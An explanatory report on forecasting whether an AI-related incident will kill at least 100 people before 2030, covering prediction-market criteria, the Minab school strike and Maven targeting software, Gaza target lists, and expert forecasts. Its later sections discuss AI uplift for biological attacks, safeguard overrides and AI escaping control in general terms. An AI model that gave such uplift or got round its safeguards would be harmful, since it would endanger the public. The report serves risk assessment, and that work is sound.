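# Will an AI-related incident kill at least 100 people before 2030?

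## Deciding what counts as an AI incident that kills 100 people

An AI-related incident is an event that causes actual harm and in which the development, use or malfunction of an artificial intelligence system played a part. Most known incidents are small, such as a fraud with a cloned voice, a wrongful arrest after a mistaken facial recognition match, or a fatal car crash. Forecasters and lawmakers have taken more interest in the possibility of a large one, for which 100 deaths is a common threshold. Whether one occurs before 2030 depends on what happens in the little over three years that remain and on how one interprets recent events.

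An incident that might count has already happened. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US air campaign against Iran, American missiles hit a primary school in the southern town of Minab and killed more than 150 people. US forces were using AI software to help choose targets. This may settle the question for someone who counts any contribution from AI, but probably not for someone who requires AI to be the main cause.

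The question predates that war. A 2021 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, contained a draft version for Metaculus, a site that pools many people's forecasts into one probability. Manifold, a prediction market where users bet play money and the price serves as the probability, has several similar questions. Each question has resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether the answer is yes or no. Forecasters are predicting the outcome under those rules, which differ much more than the questions' titles do.

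### The choices behind the wording

A question about AI incidents has to specify how much of the blame the AI must carry. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* requires that the incident would not have happened without the AI. The AI must also be fairly advanced, which excludes ordinary software bugs and narrow tools such as speech recognition. In the series of Manifold markets that starts at 100 deaths and includes *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?*, the AI must be the main cause. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* sets a slightly lower bar. It takes its definition of loss of life from the MIT AI Risk Initiative, a project that catalogues AI risks, and requires only that AI be "a primary cause". Humans may share responsibility as long as the deaths are not due solely to human error.

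Whether an incident counts can also depend on intent. A malfunction is an AI system behaving in a way its operators did not intend, and misuse is a person deliberately using an AI system to cause harm. The Metaculus question covers only malfunctions. It excludes damage that a human ordered the AI to do, and it also excludes human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the system properly. Most industrial accidents involve some negligence, so a strict reader could use the negligence clause to rule out nearly any event.

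| | Metaculus malfunction question | Manifold, "$1b or 100 lives" | Manifold, "AI disaster" series | Manifold, MIT AI Risk Initiative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 100 deaths and/or $1 billion (2021 dollars) | $1 billion, at $10 million per death | Deaths only, in steps from 100 to 1 billion | 1,000 deaths |
| Deadline | Before 2032 | Separate odds for each year to 2030 | Before 2040 | End of 2035 |
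| AI's part | Behaves unexpectedly | Direct cause; no incident without it | Main cause, through malice, recklessness or poor judgement | A primary cause, directly involved in operations |
| Misuse by a person | No | Yes, if the AI does the planning; no, if it only helps with research | No, if the AI correctly follows authorised orders | Yes |
| Running total | Framed as an event | No, single event only | Yes, if the deaths share one source | Yes, for a clearly linked chain |
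| Military use | No, if a human ordered the harm | Yes, for an AI-led strike its operators did not intend | No, if the AI correctly follows authorised orders | Yes; the rules list weapons |

The "$1b or 100 lives" market and the "and/or" question on Metaculus both count financial damage as well as deaths. Either can resolve yes without anyone dying, so its odds can't be read as the odds of 100 deaths. At $10 million a death, 100 deaths come to $1 billion, but so do 40 deaths plus $600 million in damage. A cyberattack that does $1 billion in damage also reaches that total, even if it hurts nobody.

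A fair amount also depends on the market creator's judgement. In the "AI disaster" series, the AI must have done something that "most smart people" would call malicious, reckless or poor judgement. One user asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the pathogen. The creator had not decided, but said it would depend on how plainly the staff had blundered, the laboratory's safety record, and how far the AI's contribution explained the pathogen's infectiousness and virulence. This is a large gap in the rules, because an AI-assisted biological attack is one of the main scenarios people worry about. The "$1b or 100 lives" rules are clearer, since an AI that served only as a research assistant to the attackers would not qualify.

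Two US state laws also set casualty thresholds for AI incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to plan for "catastrophic risk". The statute defines this as a risk that a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose systems, will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, had a threshold of 100 dead or injured when the legislature passed it in 2025, but later amendments changed this to California's figure of more than 50. Both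 laws count injuries, so an incident could meet either threshold without killing anyone.

### The Minab strike under these rules

Every count below puts the toll above 100, so the number of deaths is not what makes this case difficult. Airwars (2026), a group that investigates civilian harm in war, identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or under. In the first weeks, WYSU's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave a toll of at least 165, and Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* gave at least 175. In April the county prosecutor cut the official Iranian figure from 168 to 156.

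AI's role is much harder to establish. The software is the Maven Smart System, made by the US company Palantir. It is a decision-support system, meaning it ranks or recommends options, such as targets, while a person makes the final decision. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and electronic communications into one picture of the battlefield. Commanders can have it list targets by type, rank them by importance, and propose a unit and a munition for each. Since late 2024 it has also used Claude, the language model made by Anthropic. By the White House's count, US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war.

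The reports of March 2026 mostly attributed the school strike to human error rather than AI. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign, who said the military used AI mainly to find unknown or moving targets. The compound at Minab, a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, was a known, fixed site. It had probably been on a US Central Command list for years, and analysts had missed the signs that part of it was now a school, although satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance. Officials quoted in the New York Times that month called the strike "human error in wartime" and thought new technology was an unlikely cause. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the military also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

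Bloomberg's September 2026 account, which drew on people involved in the Pentagon's unpublished internal review, again linked AI to the strike. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) summarises it. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day, and some Central Command staff trusted its recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Specialists in civilian harm never assessed the site, an omission Bloomberg linked to staff cuts. Bloomberg did not report that the software ordered or carried out the attack.

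The two versions conflict less than the headlines did, because both start with an outdated record that people had failed to correct. Bloomberg's sources add that the record then passed through Maven, and that Maven's recommendation carried weight with people who should have checked it. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that AI did not necessarily create the bad intelligence, but that such systems can amplify existing failures. An article in Lawfare, a law and national security publication, described the strike as the kind of mistake the United States had previously been working to prevent. The Pentagon had hired about 166 people for that work under the Biden administration.

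The strike might have happened without Maven, since the compound was a fixed military site on an old list and a war plan drawn up by hand could easily have included it. But AI may have mattered by speeding up the targeting. According to the magazine Reason, the military used AI to select more than 1,000 targets for the opening attack, and a slower process might have reached Minab later or given someone time to check the site. Albergotti's sources suggest that the problem was perhaps too little AI, because an internet search could have found the school and software that compared old and new images might have flagged it. Anonymous accounts are not enough to settle these questions.

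The Pentagon's own findings might settle some of this, but as of early December there is no public sign of its report. In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that the investigation had sat for months with a military command while leaders held off ordering a standard intelligence review. On 20 October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said that the inquiry was continuing and that the results would come out in time, according to *Хегсет* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. Bloomberg's sources expected senior officials to hold publication until after the midterm elections of 3 November.

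On the evidence so far, the strike does not count under the Metaculus rules. Nobody has described Maven behaving in a way its operators did not expect, and the negligence clause would probably exclude the strike anyway. It does not count under the "AI disaster" rules either, because hardly anyone calls AI the main cause and the officers who ordered the attack had the authority to do so. Even if nobody authorised an attack on a school, that would not make the software the main cause.

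The "$1b or 100 lives" market is harder to judge. At $10 million a death, the toll is worth $1.57 billion, well over the $1 billion required. An AI-led strike counts under the rules if its operators did not intend it and it would not have happened under manual direction. At Minab, people directed the strike and meant to hit that site, but they were wrong about what it was. That suggests the answer is no, though a finding that the compound made the first-day list only because of Maven would put that in doubt.

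The strike does not count under the MIT rules because its death toll of 157 is well below their threshold of 1,000. If the threshold were 100 and the other rules stayed the same, it would be unclear whether the strike counted. The rules cover weapons, as well as operational advice that people follow and that investigators later cite as a main cause. They also accept reports from major news organisations such as Bloomberg. But Bloomberg's sources described too much trust in Maven alongside bad records and missing specialists, which is a weaker claim than "a primary cause". The strike does not meet California's definition either, because none of the ways to qualify covers a strike that human officers approved.

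Under the loosest wording, AI need only have contributed to an event that killed at least 100 people. If Bloomberg's sources are right, this has already happened. It therefore makes sense to ask separately whether AI will be a main cause of such an event, which is still an open question.

Maven has met the stricter causal test before, on a much smaller scale. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, it detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that two farm labourers died and a third man lost an arm. The military rejected the survivor's claim. On this account, the strike would not have happened without the detection. Maven's role became public only years later. Such delays are a problem for any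 question with a deadline, because an incident in 2029 might not be recognised as AI-related until 2035, after the question has closed.

### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's war in Gaza raises the same problem, with more deaths and less documentation. In the 2026 documentary *NAZA*, Israeli intelligence officers say they used AI to track and kill Palestinians, including civilians. The Israeli military denies the allegations, according to Reason. Yuval Abraham, one of the film's directors, reported in 2024 that a system called Lavender had marked tens of thousands of men as suspected militants and that officers checked each name only briefly.

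If that is accurate, the deaths that followed from the lists could well exceed 1,000. The Metaculus and "AI disaster" rules would still exclude them, because the software was doing what commanders wanted. The "$1b or 100 lives" rules would require a single strike that killed enough people, and proof that the strike depended on the AI. Only the MIT rules come close to counting the deaths, because a campaign run from one target list might qualify as a linked chain of incidents. An official body or a major news organisation would still have to report that AI was a primary cause of a countable set of deaths.

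### Deaths that accumulate

Gaza also shows that the answer depends heavily on whether deaths from separate events may be added together, and car crashes are the clearest example. By April 2024, when it closed its main inquiry into Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, the US road-safety regulator had reviewed 956 crashes in which 29 people died. In some of them, another car hit the Tesla. Unofficial tallies have since counted more deaths, in the dozens, but no single crash has killed close to 100 people.

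The creator of the MIT market has said that deaths from a fleet of self-driving cars would count together, even if the fleet were safer than human drivers. Roughly 40,000 people die on American roads each year. If self-driving cars did all the driving and were ten times safer, about 4,000 people would still die each year, and the market could resolve yes within months even though the cars were saving 36,000 lives a year. The narrower "AI disaster" rules add up deaths over time only if the same fault caused them, such as a braking defect that killed 100 people over several months. Even those deaths would not count on the "$1b or 100 lives" market.

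Deaths linked to chatbots are harder to classify. Seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in California in November 2025 together alleged four suicides, and more suits have followed. Each suit concerns one person or a handful, and a complaint is not a finding. The MIT rules include suicide but exclude diffuse effects on mental health unless an investigation ties a specific death toll to the system. The "$1b or 100 lives" rules are not quite consistent. They exclude cumulative damage from separate incidents, yet they list a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves as a qualifying example. The author presumably meant 100 suicides in one connected episode, but the rules do not define what counts as one.

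Running totals of deaths are best left out of this question because they measure how widely people use a technology as much as how dangerous it is. With enough use, almost any product will reach 100 deaths.

### What the incident databases can show

Two public collections of AI incidents are possible sources for a base rate, meaning how often events of this kind have happened. The AI Incident Database gathers news reports that people submit and editors review, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, runs a monitor that sorts news stories automatically. The yearly numbers are rising. Stanford University's AI Index, which draws on the AI Incident Database, lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025.

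Some of that rise is surely real, since far more people use AI than did two years ago. But both collections start from news reports, and journalists now write about AI more often. A crash or suicide that a local paper would once have reported without mentioning software may now be reported as an AI story and added to a collection. The counts therefore don't show how much of the rise comes from more harm and how much from more coverage.

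Fatal incidents are rarer, so each classification matters more, and the entries for Minab are not reassuring. The title of *Incident 1492* in the AI Incident Database cautiously describes the targeting system as "purportedly" AI-enabled and "reportedly" implicated, but the automatic classification below it lists AI as the main cause. The entry is based on two news reports, one of them a Guardian article arguing that AI was blamed when the real cause was more worrying.

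The monitor's page, the OECD's *AI Targeting Error Leads to Civilian Deaths in Iran*, is less consistent. According to its machine-written summary, a military AI system, reportedly Claude, caused the error and killed 165 to 180 people. Yet the page rates the event a "hazard", the category for harm that has not yet happened, because the software based that rating on coverage of Anthropic's contract dispute with the Pentagon. Someone counting deadly AI incidents would therefore find Minab when counting by harm type but miss it when counting by severity. Either way, the entry would not be evidence that AI caused the deaths.

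## Reading the existing forecasts for 2030

None of the large public forecasts covers exactly the question of whether an AI-related incident will kill at least 100 people before 2030. The closest ones use a different death threshold or a later deadline, and most also count financial damage.

The Metaculus figures in the table appeared in October 2025 next to an older question about AI cyberattacks, *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* (Metaculus users dschwarz and will_aldred, 2023). LEAP, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, repeatedly surveys AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are generalists with a track record of accurate short-term predictions. Its figures come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey conducted in May and June 2026.

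| Forecast | Date | Forecasters | What must happen | By the end of | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 141 | AI malfunction causing 100 deaths and/or $1 billion in damage | 2031 | 80% |
| Metaculus | October 2025 | 41 | AI malfunction causing 1,000 deaths and/or $200 billion in damage | 2031 | 40% |
| Manifold, "$1b or 100 lives" | October 2025 | 71 | $1 billion in damage, at $10 million per death | 2029 | 62% |
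| Manifold, "AI disaster" series | April 2025 | 9 on a related market | 100 deaths | 2039 | 78% |
| Manifold, MIT AI Risk Initiative | February 2026 | 6 | 1,000 deaths | 2035 | 73% |
| LEAP | May–June 2026 | Survey panel | 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | Experts 62%, superforecasters 70%, public 35% |

### What the prediction sites measure

The Metaculus and Manifold forecasts are closer than the table suggests. Metaculus's 80% chance over the roughly six years to the end of 2031 is equivalent to about 23% a year, if the risk is the same every year. At that rate, the chance by the end of 2029 would be about two in three, close to Manifold's 62%. Both forecasts predate the Minab strike.

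Both questions also count an incident that causes $1 billion in damage, and software failures are far more likely to do that than to kill 100 people. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers and cost businesses billions of dollars. One Manifold user suggested that this might already have settled the market if a chatbot had written the bug. The market's creator was reluctant to blame AI for code that a person had reviewed and submitted. As AI systems write more software with less review, a similar failure could resolve both questions as yes.

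Manifold's deaths-only series gives some idea of how much the money criterion matters. Its 78% chance of 100 deaths before 2040 implies about 38% by the end of 2029 if the risk is constant, and less if the risk grows over time. The series is also stricter about AI's role, so the money criterion doesn't explain the whole gap between 38% and 62%.

Two other Manifold markets differ even more. One, on whether AI will cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, including through misuse, stood at 32% when the LessWrong post *Probability of AI-caused disaster* compared such questions. In the other, *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause*, traders gave a 3% chance of a million deaths before 2030 from an AI whose behaviour its operators could not reasonably have predicted.

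All these prices are unreliable because so few people trade. Between July and October 2025, Manifold's odds on the "$1b or 100 lives" market rose from 55% to 62%, while the number of traders went from 70 to 71. According to the LessWrong post, traders gave 10,000 deaths before 2029 a 56% chance and 1,000 deaths 55%, although any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. In April 2025, the series with the 2040 deadline put 10,000 deaths at 36%, which is hard to reconcile with 56% for a deadline eleven years earlier. In a busy market, somebody would quickly profit from such errors, but few people bother here because the stakes are play money and the payoff is years away.

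The creator of the "$1b or 100 lives" market has said that a year with only borderline incidents may resolve as "N/A", which cancels the bets. The price therefore mostly reflects the odds of a clear yes against a clear no. After Minab, an unclear outcome looks quite likely.

Metaculus has more forecasters, but its numbers have moved a lot too. The question about 1,000 deaths and/or $200 billion was at 25% in October 2024, when Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, quoted it, and at 40% a year later. AI improved quickly in that year, so some of the increase was probably justified. On the older question by dschwarz and will_aldred, 84 forecasters gave a 1% chance that people would widely attribute a $1 billion infrastructure disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The answer was no, but almost anyone would have predicted that, so it is a weak test. A draft Metaculus question, *Will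 a rogue Artificial Intelligence system, acting autonomously*, would have counted only deaths, starting at 100, but in December 2024 it was still waiting for a moderator's approval.

### LEAP's forecast of a major harm event

LEAP's question is more useful here because its financial threshold is a hundred times higher. Few events do $100 billion in damage, so a yes resolution would probably involve deaths. But the question's deadline is 2050, so we can infer little about this decade without knowing when the forecasters expect the event.

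Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports a 25% chance by 2031, but doesn't repeat the condition that the event happens. If that condition still applies, the overall chance by 2031 is about 16% for experts (0.25 × 0.62) and about 18% for superforecasters (0.25 × 0.70). If it doesn't, the chance is 25%. The condition probably applies, because the institute states it for the 2035 forecast and the two forecasts look like points on one timeline.

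Multiplying medians gives only an approximate answer, because the expert with the middle view on whether the event will happen may not have the middle view on when. Suppose three experts give the event a 30%, 62% and 90% probability by 2050, and put 25%, 10% and 60% of that probability before 2031. The medians are 62% and 25%, which multiply to about 16%. But the experts' probabilities of the event happening before 2031 are 7.5%, 6.2% and 54%, with a median of 7.5%. Multiplying medians works well if people who think the event is more likely also expect it sooner, which seems plausible.

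The deadline also needs adjusting. "By 2031" is one or two years later than the end of 2029, depending on whether it includes 2031 itself. If the 16% to 18% probability is spread evenly over the forecast period, roughly 10% to 14% falls in the three and a half years between the survey and the end of 2029. Requiring 100 deaths and removing the financial alternative would each lower this estimate somewhat.

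The panel's estimate is far below the prediction sites' two in three. The sites' $1 billion threshold probably explains much of the difference, though the panel may also be more cautious than people who choose to bet on AI disasters.

The panel answered about three months after the Minab strike, which killed roughly three times as many people as the question requires. Anyone who thought the strike counted should have answered close to 100%. Either most of the panel did not regard it as AI-driven, or the question covered only new events.

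Forecasters most often named cyberattacks and errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure as likely causes. Autonomous or AI-assisted military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon. This ranks the causes by likelihood, so it's compatible with the view that an engineered pathogen would kill far more people than a failed power grid.

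### Forecasts of much larger catastrophes

LEAP also asked about an AI-related global catastrophe that would kill more than a tenth of humanity, or over 800 million people, within five years. The median expert gives this a 0.08% chance by 2030 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant to human workers, and a 1% chance if AI by then matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

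*Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) puts the probability at 0.3% without either assumption. It also introduced a dashboard of forecasts by four leading AI models, whose median in September for a similar catastrophe by the end of 2030 was 0.47%. AI models now match superforecasters on ordinary questions, but *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) argues that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less conventional ones.

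So the experts consider an event that causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage roughly fifty times more likely than a global catastrophe over about the same period. A tiny probability of catastrophe therefore isn't evidence that a 100-death incident is unlikely.

Superforecasters gave far lower probabilities of catastrophe in the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to a summary Hadshar wrote with the institute, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts refined their forecasts over four stages. They worked in teams and wrote out their reasoning, and the organisers gave prizes for good arguments. Nobody can check a forecast for 2100 soon, so for dates after 2030 the organisers scored people on how well they predicted other participants' forecasts.

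The median superforecaster gave a 0.01% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, again meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity, and a 0.0001% chance of extinction from AI, which the tournament treated as a population below 5,000. The AI experts gave 0.35% and 0.02%. Even after months of organised persuasion, the experts' estimates were 35 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 200 times for extinction.

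In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist at the institute, says that researchers don't know how to elicit forecasts of very unlikely events. So the true risks could be higher or lower than these small numbers.

### How accurate the forecasters have been

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did much better than a sample of the educated public. But individual superforecasters and experts did not beat simple rules that assume no change or extend the current trend.

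Both groups underestimated AI progress, superforecasters more than experts. The institute looked at three tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI reached gold-medal level in July 2025. On average, superforecasters had given the actual results a 9.7% chance, and experts 24.6%. For the Olympiad alone, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%.

The superforecasters' risk estimates may also be too low, since people who expect weaker AI should expect less danger from it. In LEAP's scenarios, the experts' estimate of catastrophe by 2030 is about twelve times as high under rapid progress as under slow progress, which suggests that expectations about progress matter a lot. But the risk also depends on whether capable AI leads to mass deaths, which scores on mathematics tests don't measure. The rule of assuming no change did well partly because many questions concerned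 unlikely events that then didn't happen, which supports the sceptics.

The institute found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and beliefs about long-term risk, so these results don't yet provide a basis for deciding which group to trust on AI deaths. The order of the two groups' estimates has also reversed for smaller events, with LEAP's superforecasters giving a major harm event by 2050 a higher probability than its experts do.

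### The MIT survey's higher numbers

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* seems far more alarming. It reports a Delphi survey of 272 experts, in which participants answer in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing the group's. The experts gave 18 of 24 types of risk at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks. The highest figures, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm.

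The survey defined an outcome as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or intangible harm on the scale of a collapse of democratic norms. The 18% estimate for concentration of power therefore includes outcomes in which nobody dies. Axios opened its article with a one-in-five chance of harm "that could kill millions", which the survey doesn't support.

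One participant objected that ordinary job losses could meet the financial thresholds. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes the example of 200 graphic designers who each lose a year's income of $50,000. At that rate, two million workers would lose $100 billion, enough to count as a catastrophe under the survey's definition. The survey also reports averages, which a few very high answers can pull up, while LEAP reports medians.

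Even assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, the experts gave each of the 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the full study, lists five that stayed above 10%.

Samotsvety's October 2024 forecast is easier to interpret because it covers only deaths. The group gave a 10% chance that AI would directly kill more than a million people in a single year within the next ten years, with individual answers ranging from 1% to 40%. They counted deaths from an AI-invented biological weapon used in a world war, so some of that 10% is the risk of a large war in which AI plays a part.

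### Officials and laboratory leaders

According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, the British and American governments' AI institutes consider a major AI-assisted cyber, biological or chemical attack "a credible concern". That phrase doesn't specify a probability and could describe a risk of 1% or 30%.

Leaders of AI laboratories have been more willing to give dates. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a US Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. The three years ended in July 2026, and no such attack is publicly known. But Amodei was predicting a capability, so the absence of an attack doesn't prove the warning wrong. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs* reports that biosecurity specialists also expect AI to raise the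 risk of a human-caused epidemic.

Their predictions about AI's abilities are easier to check, and several set dates that were too early. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks three predictions for 2025 as missed. Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code, Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AI agents to join the workforce, and xAI founder Elon Musk expected AI smarter than any human. The site selects the most prominent predictions, so this isn't a fair sample. Amodei was wrong mainly about the timing, since AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories.

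These misses are a reason to discount the leaders' dates, but the tournament's forecasters underestimated progress. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence suggest. A reasonable guess is that progress will be faster than most forecasters expect and slower than the leaders expect.

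Some of the best-known warnings are too vague or too distant to test by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) mocks the habit of making up such numbers and quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, who gives extinction more than a 10% chance within a decade. If that risk were spread evenly over the decade, the chance of extinction by the end of 2029 would be at least 3%, and the chance of 100 deaths would be at least as high. *AI Executives Believe a Serious 'Incident' Is 'Inevitable'* (Moran, 2026), in the conservative outlet PJ Media, reports a warning from AI leaders that a major incident is bound to happen, but nobody can score that prediction because it has no date or death toll.

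The speakers also have money at stake. Lennard (2026) argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and AI in warfare while executives grow very rich (*Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). Warnings can advertise a product's power, and confident dates for new abilities help attract investors. But warnings also invite regulation and give plaintiffs something to quote in court, so self-interest could lead an executive to understate the danger as easily as to exaggerate it.

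## Estimating the risk from each cause: biological attack, cyberattack, autonomous agents and physical systems

Outside war, no publicly known event in which AI played a part has killed 100 people at once. Estimates for the next three years therefore depend on how often similar disasters happen without AI and how much AI changes the odds, both of which differ a lot by cause.

### Biological attack

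Biological attack has the most detailed forecasts, although they concern disasters far deadlier than the 100-death threshold. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* describes a survey in which 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert put it at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

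AI has since done so. According to the full paper, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median respondent expected this after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had reached that level by April 2025. Models have probably also met a second condition in the survey by giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

Another scenario assumed that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make a live virus, which nobody has shown it can do. The median expert put the annual risk in that scenario at 1.25%. The median estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also prevented users from overriding their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

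If the annual risk stays constant from 2027 to 2029, the chance of at least one such epidemic is 1 − (1 − 0.003)³, or about 0.9%, at the lower rate and 1 − (1 − 0.015)³, or about 4.4%, at the higher rate. The chance of an AI-related biological incident killing at least 100 people could be higher, because attacks that kill far fewer than 100,000 people would also count, or lower, because some of the epidemics in these forecasts would have nothing to do with AI.

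AI has met the condition for the higher rate, 4.4%, but a later panel, surveyed after o3's result, gave a median of only 0.3% for 2028, even though its question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion in damage. The two panels had different members, which may explain some of the gap. People who imagine a future capability may also assume that much else will have changed by then, and worry less when it arrives and no attack follows.

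The institute had recruited the later panel to predict the result of a laboratory trial. The trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI gives beginners uplift, meaning ability beyond what other tools already give them. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, spent up to eight weeks on tasks that model making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet but not AI, while the rest could use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. Neither group received laboratory instruction beyond safety training.

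Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its results are compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to multiplying it by 2.6. AI may have helped a little, because the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. The researchers also pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model.

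Most forecasters had expected a much larger effect. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports a median forecast of 12% success without AI and 27% with it. The virologists were the least accurate, predicting 30% and 40%, while the superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was modest, but the trial tested only one route to an attack.

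The AI models in the trial are also out of date. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the models had often given bad advice. On one task, 56 people with AI seemed to have planned correctly, and 12 of them (21%) then succeeded in the lab. Only 29 of the 56 had used a plan that could have worked, so the success rate among people with a workable plan was 41%. Those 29 may have been more able than the rest, so the others might not have done as well even with better advice. But models from 2026 no longer make the same mistakes, and a repeat of the trial could well find more uplift.

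Computer-based tests show larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, found in December 2025 that the models far surpassed PhD-level experts in some areas of chemistry and biology, according to MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The laboratory trial is a reason not to treat such scores as direct measures of danger. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) had already described much of the evidence as speculative or based on immature methods.

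Researchers disagree more about how much practical skill matters. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that biosecurity specialists rely too heavily on attackers' inexperience, because some forms of misuse need only basic laboratory skills. Inexperience is also no barrier to trained scientists. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for worrying biological research, though such research is not proof of a weapons programme. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, points out that testing how much AI helps teams of experts would be considerably harder than testing how much it helps novices.

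Past biological attacks have killed few people. The Global Terrorism Database lists 33 between 1970 and 2019, with nine deaths in total. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* likewise finds that most attacks caused a handful of casualties at most. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had scientists and millions of dollars, but its biological attacks caused no known deaths. Still, 50 years is a short record for a rare event. If the risk of an attack killing at least 100 people had been 3% a year, there would have been about a one-in-five chance of seeing none in that time.

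Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tries to connect test results to the risk of an attack. Righetti's model multiplies the number of people able to make a dangerous virus by the share who would try and the share of attempts that would start an epidemic. For individuals and groups of up to five, it gives a 0.15% annual risk of an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. The risk rises to 1.0% if AI enables another 10% of science graduates to make such a virus and helps them plan. Eleven reviewers' median estimates for the two scenarios were 0.1% and 0.6%. The 2025 trial found nothing close to a ten-percentage-point gain, but its participants were mostly students and its models were weaker than today's.

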